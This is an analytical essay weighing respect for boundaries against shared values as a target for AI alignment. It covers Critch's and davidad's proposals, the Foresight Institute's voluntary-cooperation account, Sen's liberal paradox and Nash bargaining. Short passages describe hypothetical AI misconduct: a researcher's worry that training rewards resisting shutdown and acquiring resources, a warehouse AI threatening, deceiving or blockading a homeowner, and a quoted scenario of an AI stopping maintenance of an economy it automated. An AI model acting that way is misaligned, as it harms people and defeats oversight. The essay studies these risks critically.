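# Respecting boundaries instead of sharing values as a minimal target for AI alignment

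## The proposal and the terms it uses

Respect for boundaries is a proposed target for AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend. Supporters of the proposal hold that an AI with goals quite unlike ours would still be safe to live beside if it never entered another's protected domain uninvited. Such an AI would not need to care about people or share their goals, roughly as someone of another religion and another party can be a good neighbour. The essay *Being nicer than Clippy* similarly describes AI risk as in large part a sharper version of the existing human problem of keeping a balance of power among agents with different values.

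A protected domain is what an agent alone has the right to decide about, such as its body, its mind or its home. The boundary is what separates the inside of the agent from its surroundings. In *«Boundaries», Part 1*, the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch (2022) says he could equally have called it a membrane, and gives as examples a cell membrane, a person's skin, the fence around a family's yard, a firewall around a local network, a lasting separation between two social groups, and a national border. In a later post, *Acausal normalcy* (2023), he distinguishes demands that concern a boundary, such as that people get his consent before entering his home, from other demands, such as that they keep up with each season's fashions.

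A crossing is any influence that passes through a boundary, welcome or not. A violation is a crossing that the agent inside did not allow by its own decision process. A surgeon's knife crosses a patient's skin, but this is not a violation if the patient has agreed to the operation. Critch defines respecting a boundary as making one's approach depend on the consent of whoever is on the other side.

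Taken strictly, this definition counts far too much as a violation, including the noise of a passing lorry that enters a bedroom without permission. Critch treats boundaries as approximate, and in *«Boundaries», Part 3b* (2022) he describes an electrician working in a house who overhears the householder talking on the phone about a television series and joins in with a joke. Nobody would complain to the company about that. The householder would have reason to complain if the electrician rigged the thermostat to send messages from the householder's email account, even though he had touched only electrical things.

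### Why not shared values

The more familiar target is shared values, meaning an AI that wants the outcomes people want, or would want on reflection. This would be the better target if anyone could be sure of achieving it, because such an AI would help before anyone asked and would notice harms that no rule covered.

The first problem with aligning AI to shared values is deciding whose values to use. In *Gaming the Future*, Allison Duettmann (2024) writes that some people would like to grow a pristine garden and others to explore new worlds. She expects such differences to become more apparent as artificial minds with their own aims join in. The Foresight Institute's *9. WELCOME NEW PLAYERS*, the AI chapter in an earlier version of the book, adds that philosophers have argued over these disagreements since philosophy began without settling them. Even if humans did agree, their values might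 not suit later minds.

Even if people did agree on values, someone would still have to write them down. The same chapter quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first alignment researchers, who wants superintelligent systems to aim at outcomes that are "high-value, normative, beneficial for intelligent life over the long run". He finds no better short word for this than "good". That is fine as a statement of the aim, but it gives an engineer very little to work with.

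Training adds a further gap. Critch describes three nested loops. The innermost is the finished model running, the next is the training that shaped it, and the outermost is people trying out different specifications of what they want. Training can miss what people meant, which researchers call a failure of outer alignment, and the running model can depart from what training was meant to produce, which they call a failure of inner alignment. The Foresight chapter draws a parallel with evolution, which favoured parents who looked after their children because the children then survived. Parents do so out of love, without thinking of their genes. An AI's trained habits might likewise turn into aims its developers never chose. One researcher whom Robert Wilbin interviewed thinks something similar is happening, because nearly every training run also rewards a model for persisting, acquiring resources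 and not letting anyone shut it down.

That last worry does not by itself support boundaries, because a process that fails to instil kindness may also fail to instil respect for boundaries. Critch strongly suspects that AI systems would not discover and obey norms about boundaries on their own. The case for the smaller target therefore has to rest on boundaries being simpler and easier to observe than values. Critch argues that outsiders can often observe where a boundary lies, but can only infer a preference from what somebody does. However, *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues that the less human an AI's motives are, the harder it is for people to predict how those motives will apply in a given case. An AI that respects boundaries but keeps its alien goals has this drawback.

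### Ana's house

Suppose an AI runs a chain of warehouses and wants to build another one on the plot where Ana's house stands. It has no ill will toward her. It can offer to buy the plot, threaten her, deceive her, or buy all the land around her and close the road to her house.

If the AI shared Ana's values, or humanity's, it would have to weigh what the house means to her against what the warehouse would do for everyone else, and it might well decide to build elsewhere without contacting her. If it only respects boundaries, it needs to know much less. It has to know that the house is hers to sell or keep, and it has to accept a refusal.

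Buying is therefore fine. If Ana considers the AI's offer and signs, anything that crosses her boundary afterwards, such as surveyors or bulldozers, does so with her permission. The AI doesn't have to care about her for this to work. Duettmann says people tend to agree only to deals they expect to benefit from, so she thinks consent makes goodwill much less necessary.

The rule forbids the AI from threatening to tear off Ana's roof. Tearing it off would be a violation, but the threat is only words, and if Ana signs to save her roof, her signature does come from her own decision process. The signature doesn't count because the AI obtained it by raising the prospect of a violation. In the revised second chapter of the Foresight book, *2. Skim the Manual* (2025), Duettmann describes the spread of voluntary dealings as a growing freedom to say no without anyone forcing the matter, and Ana has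 lost that freedom. Critch reaches the same conclusion differently, listing "don't threaten to attack people" among the norms that keep a home safe to return to when a negotiation fails.

Suppose the AI falsely tells Ana that the city is about to condemn her house. She agreed to a conversation, so speaking to her does not cross her boundaries, but she agreed to receive information, not lies. Critch proposes a norm that people who let someone else affect their beliefs should get true and helpful beliefs in return. Adding this norm makes the rule forbid the lie. Otherwise, one would have to argue that Ana did not consent to the sale that took place, because she agreed to it on the basis of false information. Most people would accept either argument. It is less clear how they would judge an AI that told no lies but didn't mention a planned railway station that will triple the price of the land.

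The fourth course is the hard one. The AI buys every neighbouring plot from owners who are glad to sell, so it now owns the lane to Ana's door, and it puts a gate across it. Ana can't get to work or have groceries delivered, though the AI has not touched her, her house or her beliefs. Whether this is a violation depends on how far her protected domain extends. If it stops at her fence, the AI has respected it. If it includes some way of reaching the rest of the world, the gate is as much a violation as a broken window, and somebody has to specify how much access she is entitled to, to what, and at whose expense.

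The closed lane also lets the AI make a new kind of threat, which is to close the road unless the other person sells. If the AI has a right to close the road, it is threatening to do something permissible, so the argument against threatening the roof does not apply. Some writers would still forbid the threat. In *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, Eric Neyman (2025) proposes a superhuman AI with the narrow job of keeping the world's peace, which includes preventing extortion as well as invasion. In his example, the United States threatens to publish drawings of Muhammad unless Muslim countries sign a deal. Publishing drawings does not cross a border the way an army does, so he needs a rule about fair bargaining in addition to the one about borders.

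In a comment under *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* (2023), an online collection of writing on the subject, a reader describes a larger version of the closed road. An AI automates the whole economy, waits until people have forgotten how to run it, and then stops maintaining the machines. Everyone dies, though no one's boundary was crossed. The compiler replied that if the AI had promised to support people, breaking the promise would be a kind of theft. That is a fair answer where there was a promise, but it doesn't cover Ana's case, because nobody had promised her the lane.

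### Different claims by different people

The idea has two main sources, both from 2022. The Foresight Institute, an organisation concerned with the long-term future of technology, published *Gaming the Future* that year, a book by Duettmann, Christine Peterson and Mark S. Miller. Duettmann published a simplified and updated version online between October 2024 and 2025. The book is mainly about a whole civilisation, rather than what should go on inside one AI. It proposes that people, institutions and AI systems with different goals deal with one another through "voluntary cooperation", in which each party is free to refuse. This relies on there being many such parties, each able to check the others. On this account, if the warehouse AI behaves well towards Ana, it will be partly because others are able to act against it.

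Critch's posts appeared on the forum LessWrong between July and December 2022. He thought game theory was missing a concept, and his index to the *«Boundaries» Sequence* outlines a path from there to gaps in approaches to AI alignment and then to the risk of human extinction. *«Boundaries», Part 3a* (2022) defines boundaries formally, building on the Markov blanket, a set of variables that makes the inside and outside of a system statistically independent once their values are known. Critch thinks boundaries are more fundamental than preferences, and he writes that whether AI will cause human extinction depends very much on whether certain boundaries hold, including those of the human body and mind.

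Critch doesn't promise that an AI which respected boundaries would be safe. Even if people can't survive unless the boundaries of their bodies hold, their survival may depend on other things too. In *Acausal normalcy* he tells readers looking for a comprehensive solution to AI safety that they won't find it there. He offers a theory of what boundaries are and of why agents of very different kinds might come to recognise them.

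David Dalrymple, a researcher who goes by davidad, turned boundaries into an alignment target. In a January 2023 comment reproduced in the compilation, he named "defend the boundaries of existing sentient beings" as his current favourite target for an advanced AI. He thought it much less ambitious and idiosyncratic than human values. He also preferred it to corrigibility, the property of an AI that lets people correct it or switch it off. He called corrigibility "anti-natural" and "buck-passing" (presumably because it leaves open what those people should tell the AI to do).

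Defending a boundary requires much more than respecting it. An AI can respect Ana's boundary by staying off her land, but to defend it, the AI must also stop a competitor's machines from driving over her fence, so it has to watch the fence and be stronger than the competitor. Dalrymple's plan for getting such protection has people check an AI's proposals against a formal safety specification. The plan also depends on a stronger claim than any in Critch, that some short list of conditions, with boundaries prominent on it, would make human survival very likely. Even so, in the dialogue *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* (2024), he agreed that protecting boundaries will not be sufficient for all of safety, and that things like clean air and clean water would probably need their own conditions.

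In April 2023 Duettmann brought these strands together in *Boundaries-based security and AI safety approaches*, on the ground that respecting a boundary, for people and programs alike, means using only the channels that the other party has opened from within. The strands have since changed, and Dalrymple in particular has become much more hopeful about shared values. In January 2026 he told Vals, in *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism, and the most important actions*, that AI systems now understand human values and can reflect on themselves well enough that their development is probably heading somewhere acceptable. He put the remaining risk at 5 to 8 per cent and called that unacceptable. He also expects independent minds to arrive at a principle of non-coercion, so his newer view keeps part of the older target. But if he is right, one of the main reasons for settling for a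 minimal target, that shared values are out of reach, is weaker than when he wrote his comment.

The proposal raises four separate questions, and someone could accept Critch's account of a boundary yet doubt that any AI would respect one. The first question is what counts as a boundary, which determines whether the lane belongs to Ana's domain. The second is what would make the boundary hold. It could be the AI's own restraint, enforcement by a stronger party, or a proof, before anyone switches the system on, that it will not break the rule. The third is whether respect for boundaries is easier to specify and teach than shared values, which depends partly on how sharply people can draw the line and partly on what an AI learns from training on it. The fourth is whether respecting boundaries would be enough, since an AI could do so perfectly and still leave Ana in an undamaged house with no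 way to reach a shop.

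## The Foresight Institute's account: voluntary cooperation between agents with different goals

In *Gaming the Future*, Duettmann, Peterson and Miller describe civilisation as a game that people inherit, play for a while and pass on. They look for rules that would suit players who want very different things, and they propose voluntary cooperation. They make most of the case for it before they discuss AI.

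### From different values to deals

The opening chapter, *Meet the Players*, draws on a psychological theory that moral judgements come mostly from intuition and that people look for reasons only when asked. If that is right, argument alone is unlikely to bring everyone to the same values. People still manage to live together, partly because they are alike enough to guess how others will react to them.

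The authors expect this to get harder. They cite the economist Robin Hanson, who thinks social change has sped up along with growth and technology, so values should drift apart faster too. Hanson has also described an economy of brain emulations (software copies of human brains) that care less than we do about art, sex or raising children. Those minds would at least start out human, unlike AI systems that work nothing like a brain.

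For now the authors recommend the Silver Rule, which tells people not to do to others what they would not want done to themselves. It is more modest than the Golden Rule because it doesn't involve guessing what would please someone. But it still relies on judging from one's own case, so an AI that doesn't mind being copied or paused for a year would learn very little from it about how to treat Ana.

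The account therefore relies on revealed preferences, meaning what an agent's choices show about what it wants. An agent needs only to have goals and act as though it makes choices. It is enough to see whether the agent accepts a particular offer, without working out its whole ranking of possible worlds.

They illustrate this with a diagram of two players, Alice and Bob. A dot in the centre marks the world as it is, one axis shows what Alice prefers, and the other shows what Bob prefers. Suppose the centre is (0, 0), with Alice's gain written first, and two changes are possible, one to (+10, −3) and one to (+4, +2). Someone who wanted to maximise total welfare would choose the first, because its total is 7 and the second's is 6. But Bob would lose by the first change and would fight it, while both players would help to bring about the second. The authors call such a change Pareto-preferred,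 after the economist Vilfredo Pareto, because at least one party prefers it and nobody prefers things as they were.

Totals also require a way to compare Alice's units with Bob's. If Alice's choices reveal only which outcomes she prefers to which others, we can multiply all her figures by any positive number *a*. The total for the change Bob dislikes is then 10*a* − 3, which is positive if *a* is above 0.3 and negative if it is below, so whether the change does more good than harm depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. The other change becomes (4*a*, +2), which is good for both players whatever *a* is. The Foresight Institute's account accepts totals as a rough guide among humans, but removes the line between positive and negative totals from its diagram when the players have very different minds.

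If Bob refuses, Alice may still be able to get his agreement by offering him something in return. If it lowers her payoff by 4 and raises his by 4, the payoffs from her project change from (+10, −3) to (+6, +1), and he has a reason to agree. Because he can refuse, she has to share the gain to go ahead.

People sometimes refuse deals that would benefit them. In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to divide a prize, and if the other rejects the proposal, neither gets anything. People often reject very unequal splits. The Foresight Institute's account attributes this to envy and a sense of fairness, which narrow the range of deals humans can reach. A reader commented under the chapter that refusing can be sensible, because someone who accepts one token out of ten will never be offered more. The author who replied agreed, and said that voluntary cooperation should be the strategy whether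 or not it leads to Pareto-preferred outcomes. It often does, which this view treats as a bonus.

### Refusal and internal logic

Unless each side could have refused a deal, the deal is not evidence that both expect to gain from it. This is why *Meet the Players* makes the right to cooperate depend on a right not to cooperate. People use the right not to cooperate all the time without noticing. In one example, Carol and Dave live somewhere else, have never heard of Alice and Bob, and make their own arrangements. If one pair's arrangement fails, the other pair's can go ahead.

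It is fairly clear what consent means for a person, but less clear what it means for a program. An earlier version of the second chapter, the Foresight Institute's *Skim the Manual*, describes humans as freely consenting and the interactions of non-human players as "based on their 'internal logic'". This connects to boundaries because respecting another entity's boundary means dealing with it so that its own internal logic produces its reaction. The book's examples are the norms people have about one another's bodies, and software objects whose contents other objects cannot alter.

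This test protects AI systems as well as people. If Ana's lawyer secretly edited the warehouse AI to make it pay ten times the market price, the AI's offer would not be voluntary, because the lawyer would have changed the logic that produced it.

But the internal-logic test is too weak by itself. Someone who hands over a wallet at gunpoint is also acting according to their own internal logic, and probably reasoning quite well. The diagram makes it easier to see what is wrong with the robbery. The robber drags Bob from 0 down to −20, then offers to let him back up to −1, which is better than −20 but still worse than where he started. Ruling out threats requires both the internal-logic test and a fixed starting point that nobody may lower to improve their bargaining position.

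Even honest parties who both want a deal may fail to make one. In the book's example, Bob would give Alice 10 shekels now for a gourd later. Alice is anonymous, so once she has the money she has no reason to deliver. Bob expects this and doesn't pay, so they both lose a trade they wanted. The book proposes holding the money in escrow, with a mechanism that pays Alice when she proves she has delivered. According to the book, many larger failures of cooperation have the same form, with millions of players instead of two.

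### The trap of pre-emptive attack

Suppose Alice goes ahead with the change to (+10, −3) anyway, because she gains more than Bob loses. Bob expects this and considers striking first. Alice anticipates this and considers weakening him before he can. The Foresight Institute's account calls this a Hobbesian trap, after Thomas Hobbes, in which each side attacks because it expects the other to.

A fight can break out even if neither side wants one. Suppose that neither side loses anything if both keep the peace, that a side that strikes first loses 2 while its victim loses 10, and that if both strike at once, each loses 5. If Bob were sure that Alice would keep the peace, he would too. But if he thinks she will strike with probability *p*, he loses 10*p* on average by waiting and 2(1 − *p*) + 5*p* = 2 + 3*p* by striking. He therefore loses less by striking once *p* is above 2/7, or about 29 per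 cent. Alice can do the same calculation about Bob, and she knows that he is doing it about her, so moderate fear on each side can be enough to start a fight.

Because the trap depends on beliefs, it doesn't require a real threat. In its chapter on AI, the Foresight Institute applies this to a single AI system that could take over the world. If governments believed a rival was about to have one, they would have a reason to attack the rival, even if such a system were impossible to build.

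In the Foresight Institute's account, the way out is for everyone to treat voluntary dealing as a Schelling point, a solution that people settle on without agreement because each expects the others to pick it. The illustration comes from the economist Thomas Schelling, who developed the idea. Two players who cannot communicate each write down a claim on 100 dollars, and they get what they claimed only if the claims add up to no more than 100. Most people would write 50. Rivers and mountain ranges often become borders for a similar reason, since each army can see them and expects the other to see them too.

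The Foresight Institute's account also uses the US Constitution as an example. It describes two political factions that would each like to rewrite the Constitution but leave it in place because both fear what a convention might produce. Similarly, someone who could occasionally gain by forcing others may still prefer a general rule against force, because weakening the rule helps everyone else break it too. In the diagram, a reliable rule keeps *p* low.

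The Foresight Institute offers the long decline of violence as evidence that voluntarism is already becoming a Schelling point. It cites estimates that violence caused between under 5 and about 60 per cent of deaths in prehistoric and stateless societies, compared with 0.04 per cent of deaths worldwide in 2007. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the 2007 figure covers only international violence and leaves out murders and civil wars. In the same chapter, the institute notes Cirillo and Taleb's worry that the peace among major powers since 1945 may only be a gap between wars that happen about once a century. A fall in killing is also only indirect evidence of consent, since people may be peaceful because they are afraid.

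It is also harder to agree on what is voluntary than on where a river runs. The 50-dollar answer stands out because there is only one equal split. "Don't force anyone" stands out in the same way only among players who already agree on what counts as force, and they might not agree about the gate across Ana's lane. According to a note to the chapter, some situations justify a breach of voluntarism, but exceptions grow. Its example is a 1976 arrangement for emergency powers in the United States, under which 35 emergencies were still active in 2020. The note adds that people can often reach the same good result by voluntary means if they look for them, and it mentions a school of parenting that tries to raise children without ever overriding their will.

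Peterson, Miller and Duettmann do not think a Schelling point solves every version of the trap. In an earlier paper, *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, they consider a shared defence system against weapons built by advanced nanotechnology. Everyone would gain if all sides switched it on together, but a side that finished early could attack instead, and the others know this. They write that they "see no simple answer to this challenge".

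### What follows for AI

The book's boldest claim about AI is about AIs in a world that is both voluntary and multipolar, meaning that there are many powers and none dominates: "we need not worry about their goal structure". If this is right, nobody has to settle whose values an AI should have or find out whether training has instilled them.

The Foresight Institute's account sets demanding conditions. An AI's drives to acquire resources and stay in existence are harmless only as long as it can't satisfy them without others' voluntary cooperation. The rest of the world must remain much bigger than any single entity, because an entity that grew too large would have little reason to keep to the common rule. Computers must be secure against attack, and machines that let an AI act physically must be placed so that they keep one another in check.

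For Ana, this means that the warehouse AI can want her plot as badly as it likes, provided it can get the plot only by making an offer she accepts. The conclusion follows almost trivially, because an AI that cannot do anything to Ana without her agreement will not do anything to her without it. The substantive claim is that these conditions are easier to bring about than good goals in an AI.

Peterson and colleagues argue for this mainly from history. They count companies and states as superintelligences already, in the sense that they can do far more than any individual and have interests of their own. Civilisation has lived with them for a long time and has "survived largely successfully". They add that if people knew how to give a powerful AI the right goal, they would also know how to stop it from taking over, and should use that knowledge to spread the technology among many owners.

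Companies and states are made of people, though, and need them as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. This gives them a reason to stay on good terms with the population, and an AI might not have that reason. It is also doubtful that installing the right goal would prevent a takeover, because a developer might be able to install it in its own system but have no influence over anyone else's.

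Goals also affect whether the Schelling point holds. A player keeps to the voluntary rule because it expects to gain from it over many rounds, and the strength of that reason depends on what the player wants. An AI that cared only about finishing one project this year would have much less reason to preserve the rule than one with long-term plans, and an AI that expected to win outright would have almost none. So we can ignore goals only while the other conditions hold firmly, and whether AIs help to maintain those conditions depends partly on their goals.

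### Who starts where

The diagram takes the centre dot, the present situation, as given. We can use it to check whether a change is better for both players than the present, but not whether the present is fair. If someone took Bob's house last year, returning it would make the thief worse off, so the return is not Pareto-preferred. The thief could demand payment for returning it, and on the diagram this would count as an ordinary trade.

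Ana's lane shows how much depends on the starting point. Suppose an open lane is worth 8,000 euros to her and a closed one is worth 3,000 to the AI. If she has a right of way, the AI needs her consent to close the lane and cannot profitably offer her enough, so the lane stays open and she pays nothing. If the AI may do what it likes with the lane, the lane starts out closed, and Ana has to pay between 3,000 and 8,000 euros to get it opened. If she doesn't have 3,000 euros, it stays closed. If she can pay, the lane ends up open in both cases and every step is voluntary, but in the second case she has paid for something she would have had for free in the first.

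This is an instance of a result named after the economist Ronald Coase. If ownership is clear and bargaining costs nothing, trade reaches a Pareto-efficient outcome (one where nobody can be made better off without making someone else worse off) whoever owned what at the start. Peterson and colleagues rely on this result, and they recognize that it makes initial ownership very important to the people concerned. They expect advanced AI to leave human skills with little or no economic value, so people will need capital to have anything to trade. To provide it, they borrow the engineer Eric Drexler's proposal for an Inheritance Day, a single day on which everyone alive would receive an equal, permanent and tradeable share of the unclaimed resources of space. They would release most of it gradually from a trust, so that people with no experience of managing capital don't lose it through early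 mistakes.

Equal shares come from a separate judgement about what people are owed, made before any trading starts, and don't follow from the diagram. The proposal also leaves existing property on Earth alone, because the authors expect that redistributing it would meet political opposition. They give the same kind of reason for keeping the US Constitution. Avoiding a fight is a sensible reason to start from the present arrangement, but it doesn't show that Ana should have to pay for the lane.

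Third parties raise a similar difficulty. Ana's neighbours sold their plots willingly, and they and the AI were pleased with the deal. But it wasn't Pareto-preferred if Ana counts, because it left her worse off. *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks* says only that voluntary dealings tend, "imperfectly", to benefit those who take part without harming those who don't. *Coercion contract and the limits of the market* (2007) describes an older version of the idea, the principle of free contract, which holds that governments should not stop a voluntary agreement that doesn't harm people outside it. American courts often treated freedom of contract as a kind of property right, and in cases such as *Lochner v. New York* (1905) they struck down limits on working hours for infringing it. A legislature that wanted the limits could have replied that the courts were taking the employers' stronger position as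 the natural starting point.

Letting anyone who would be worse off veto the deal might protect Ana, but the same rule would let a neighbour who dislikes the colour of her curtains veto them. Someone has to decide which losses count, and this means deciding where each person's domain ends.

### Sen's liberal paradox

Even with clear domains, giving people control over their own affairs can conflict with moving to outcomes that everybody prefers. The economist Amartya Sen proved this in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970) and illustrated it with a single copy of the novel *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. He presented the result as disturbing for principles of social choice.

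Mr Prude thinks the book is harmful. He would like nobody to read it, but he would rather read it himself than let Mr Lewd be corrupted further. Mr Lewd enjoys the thought of Prude having to read it. If Prude won't, Lewd would like to read it himself, and he thinks it would be a waste if nobody did.

| | Likes best | Second | Likes least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
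| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

Each man now gets a small private right to choose between reading the book himself and nobody reading it. Prude chooses nobody, and Lewd chooses to read it, which leaves only the outcome where Lewd reads the book. But both men prefer Prude reading it to Lewd reading it, so a rule that follows unanimous preferences rejects that outcome too, and none of the three remains.

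Suzumura (2007), in *Choice, Opportunities, and Procedures*, gives each person *i* a protected sphere, a set of pairs of outcomes that concern only *i*. If the pair (*x*, *y*) is in the sphere and *i* prefers *x* to *y*, society must not choose *y* when *x* is available. Suzumura states the general result that no rule for making social choices can respect such spheres for at least two people, follow unanimous preferences and work for every possible set of preferences. Suzumura regards the logic as beyond doubt, so at least one of these requirements must be relaxed.

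The example depends on nosy preferences, since each man cares a lot about what the other reads. The book's approach can't exclude such preferences, because it is supposed to work for agents with any goals. An AI might have strong preferences about what people read, eat or think without entering anyone's house.

A natural reply is that people can trade their rights. Prude could promise to read the book if Lewd promises not to, and both prefer this to Lewd reading it. Pedro Schwartz argues in an essay for Econlib that property alone removes the problem. If Lewd owns the only copy, he can sell it to Prude at a high price, and Prude can lock it away. Neither trade violates anyone's rights, because trading a right is a way of exercising it.

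I think this reply succeeds for the sale, where there is one object to hand over.

Prude and Lewd's exchange of promises is harder to enforce than Alice's trade. Once Lewd has promised not to read the book, Prude would rather not read it either, just as Alice would rather keep both the shekels and the gourd. An escrow agent can confirm that a gourd has arrived, but someone would have to watch both men at home to confirm that Prude is reading and Lewd is not. Enforcing the exchange would therefore intrude on the private sphere that the rights were meant to protect.

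Another reply is to redefine rights. *Buchanan as classical liberal* treats them as separate sets of permitted actions, from which each person chooses independently. Prude leaves the book alone and Lewd reads it, without contradiction, although both would have preferred a different outcome. Sugden (1993) calls this the procedural approach in *Rights*. He argues that if rights matter because people could agree to them, there are good reasons not to trade one violation off against another.

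The procedural approach also deals with a conflict that doesn't depend on any unanimous preference. Suppose Ana wants her house to be the same colour as her neighbour's, and the neighbour wants the colours to differ. If each has a right to the outcome they prefer whenever the outcomes differ only in the colour of their own house, every combination of colours violates somebody's right. If each has only a right to paint their own house, they may keep repainting for years, but neither violates the other's rights.

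The answer that the reader of *Meet the Players* received puts the book on the procedural side, since it keeps voluntary cooperation even where the outcome is not Pareto-preferred. This position no longer guarantees that civilisation will move towards worlds that are better for everyone, only that it often will. *Constitutional and Liberal Rights* (1996) suggests that the loss may be small, because such paradoxes will be unlikely and do little damage if all members of a community agree on a constitution and its writers choose the right actions to protect. That is plausible for people who know roughly what their neighbours want to keep private. It is less so for very different minds, and Mapping Ignorance reports a proof by the philosopher Hun Chung that the conflict can return when people understand and describe the same events differently.

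Sen's own solution, as quoted by Schwartz, was for people to develop "values and preferences that respect each other's privacy and personal choices". In Suzumura's formal version, a liberal is someone who asks society to count only those of his preferences that are compatible with other people's choices in their own spheres. One liberal is enough for this solution to work. If Lewd is liberal, he still wishes Prude would read the book but doesn't want that wish to count, so the unanimous preference disappears and Lewd reads the book himself.

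This solution requires at least one party to care about the other's domain in the right way, which is a small shared value. The Foresight account was meant to work without any shared values. Under its rules, an AI with strong views about how Ana should live doesn't have to set those views aside, and may offer her money to change her habits, as long as she is free to refuse.

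## Critch's argument that boundaries fix what each side falls back on

On the Foresight Institute's diagram, who loses from the open lane depends on where the centre dot lies, and the diagram gives no method for placing it. Critch found the same gap in the mathematical theory of bargaining and proposed using boundaries to fill it. Someone who can leave a negotiation and go home has a definite fallback, as long as something protects that home from whatever happened in the negotiation.

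### What utility theory leaves out

Economists usually describe an agent's preferences with numbers called utilities, following axioms that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern laid down in the 1940s. The scale of these numbers is arbitrary. So is the zero point, since adding the same amount to all of Ana's utilities doesn't change her choices. If she assigns 0 to losing her house, 8 to keeping it and 10 to selling it well, then 100, 108 and 110 describe the same preferences. Her utilities therefore don't determine which outcome is neutral, meaning that dealing with the AI has left her neither better nor worse off.

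It is also hard to predict what players will do. An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing only their own. Suppose Ana and the AI divide 10 units every month, and each will stop dealing with the other for good if the other demands more than the usual share. Splitting the units evenly is an equilibrium, because neither gains by asking for more. Giving 9 to the AI and 1 to Ana is also an equilibrium, because she does better with 1 a month than with nothing. Results called folk theorems show that many outcomes can be equilibria when players meet repeatedly or can make commitments to each other. Critch complains that these theorems leave "zillions" of possible outcomes and hardly any guidance about which to expect or recommend.

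Bargaining theory offers ways to pick one. The best-known, the Nash bargaining solution, selects the outcome that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over the disagreement point, which is what each side gets if bargaining fails. If the AI gets *x* and Ana gets *y*, and their fallbacks are *d*₁ and *d*₂, the product is (*x* − *d*₁)(*y* − *d*₂). The missing zero doesn't affect the choice, because adding 100 to all of Ana's utilities raises *y* and *d*₂ equally. But someone has to specify the fallbacks. The mathematician John Nash, in *The Bargaining Problem*, also assumed that the two sides were equally skilled at bargaining and fully informed about each other's tastes, which are strong assumptions for a householder and a superhuman negotiator.

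### What a threat does to the fallback

Suppose a deal between Ana and the AI would produce 10 units for them to split, with *x* going to the AI and *y* to Ana. If both get 0 when talks fail, the Nash solution maximises *xy* and gives them 5 each. Now suppose the AI can credibly threaten to wreck Ana's roof if she refuses its terms, which would leave the AI with −1 and Ana with −4. The Nash solution now maximises (*x* + 1)(*y* + 4). This product is largest when its two factors are equal, so the AI gets 6.5 and Ana gets 3.5.

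Her roof is intact, but she has lost 1.5 units because the AI could have damaged it, so a protected home is worth 1.5 units to her in this deal. More generally, if carrying out the threat costs the AI *c* and harms her by *h*, the AI gets 5 + (*h* − *c*)/2, so the AI gains from the threat whenever carrying it out would hurt her more than it would hurt the AI. If *h* is 20 and *c* is still 1, Ana ends up with −4.5, which means she gives up everything the deal produces and pays 4.5 from her savings.

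In *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953), Nash extended his theory to cases like this one. Critch credits him with seeing that what happens outside a negotiation can depend on what people do inside it. If a business partner won't meet your price, you go home. If he threatens you, you may go to the police, and then his fallback becomes jail.

The theory doesn't easily explain why Ana should believe the AI's threat. Once talks have failed, wrecking the roof would only make the AI worse off by 1, so it would rather leave. Nash's model requires something that holds each side to its threat. Abreu and Pearce (2015) found in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats* that enforcement is much less of a problem when two parties can make contracts and keep dealing with each other indefinitely. The warehouse AI might also have a reason to carry out a threat against one householder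 if it expects to bargain with a thousand more.

### Three ways to find the fallback

Critch identifies what each side can fall back on by asking what protections exist before the negotiation begins. He first looks for a strong physical barrier. If there isn't one, he looks for a social convention that protects the boundary. If there is no such convention, he asks whether the parties would have agreed to respect each other's boundaries behind a veil of ignorance, where people choose rules without knowing which party they will be.

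A barrier's strength depends on who is on the other side. Ana's walls and locks will stop most burglars but not a demolition machine, so a more capable opponent forces her to rely on convention sooner. A good wall can also remove the need to bargain, as in an example from a 1954 lecture by the philosopher Richard Braithwaite. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics* describes the lecture as the first formal use of game theory by a professional philosopher on an ethical problem. Braithwaite's neighbours Luke and Matthew are musicians who can hear each other and have to divide up the playing time. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Game Theory and Ethics*, the Nash solution gives Luke a share of 1/14 and Matthew 13/14. Matthew gets more because he minds much less when both play at once. With a soundproof wall, both could play all evening without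 having to divide the time.

Conventions are harder to inspect than walls, but they are still facts about what people do. David Friedman, in Cato Unbound's *A Positive Account of Rights* (2010), argues that law can't ultimately sustain them. If Ana's house is hers because the police will arrest intruders, something must make the police do so, and something else must sustain that. He thinks conventions rest instead on a Schelling point made up of lines that each person believes mark what is theirs and will accept large losses to defend.

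This could protect Ana even without a court. If the AI is certain that she will reject anything below 5, it gains nothing by threatening her, since it must either back down or lose 1 by damaging a roof. But the AI may have committed itself too, and if neither gives way, they end up at (−1, −4). Her stubbornness also deters the AI only because the AI loses something by attacking. Her willingness to bear large losses would not help much against an opponent that could take the house with little loss and keep the plot.

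The method has limits in wars, which Critch describes as conflicts over violated boundaries and over what new boundaries will exist afterwards. When the parties are bargaining over the border itself, it can't also be the fixed position they fall back on if they don't agree.

### The agreement nobody made

Critch suggests that even if neither walls nor conventions protect Ana, she and the AI might already have agreed "acausally" to respect each other's boundaries. He means that each could work out the agreement without contacting the other. He offers this as a research idea, and it needs more support than he gives it.

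Someone with an equal chance of being Ana or the AI gets 5 for certain if homes are protected. If homes aren't protected, they get either 6.5 or 3.5, which also averages 5. A threat that nobody carries out only moves units from one party to the other, so a person who doesn't mind risk has no reason to prefer protection.

Protection gives a better average result if negotiations sometimes fail. If one in ten fails, the average with safe homes is 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. Without them it is 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 2.5 = 4.25, because each failure now leaves the parties with an average of −2.5 each. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* describes failed negotiation as a serious risk for AI systems, because early general AIs might be poor bargainers despite their other abilities and could cause a war by making incompatible demands. However,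 these averages add the AI's units to Ana's, which the Foresight account avoided because there is no fixed scale for comparing them.

A larger difficulty is that the AI is not behind the veil. It knows it has the demolition machines. Ana would have sold her house for a hundred million euros if anyone had offered, but nobody thinks this obliges her to sell now. Saying that the AI should honour a deal it would have made in a situation it was never in amounts to the moral claim that it ought to treat Ana as it would want to be treated in her place. An AI moved by that claim already shares a value with us.

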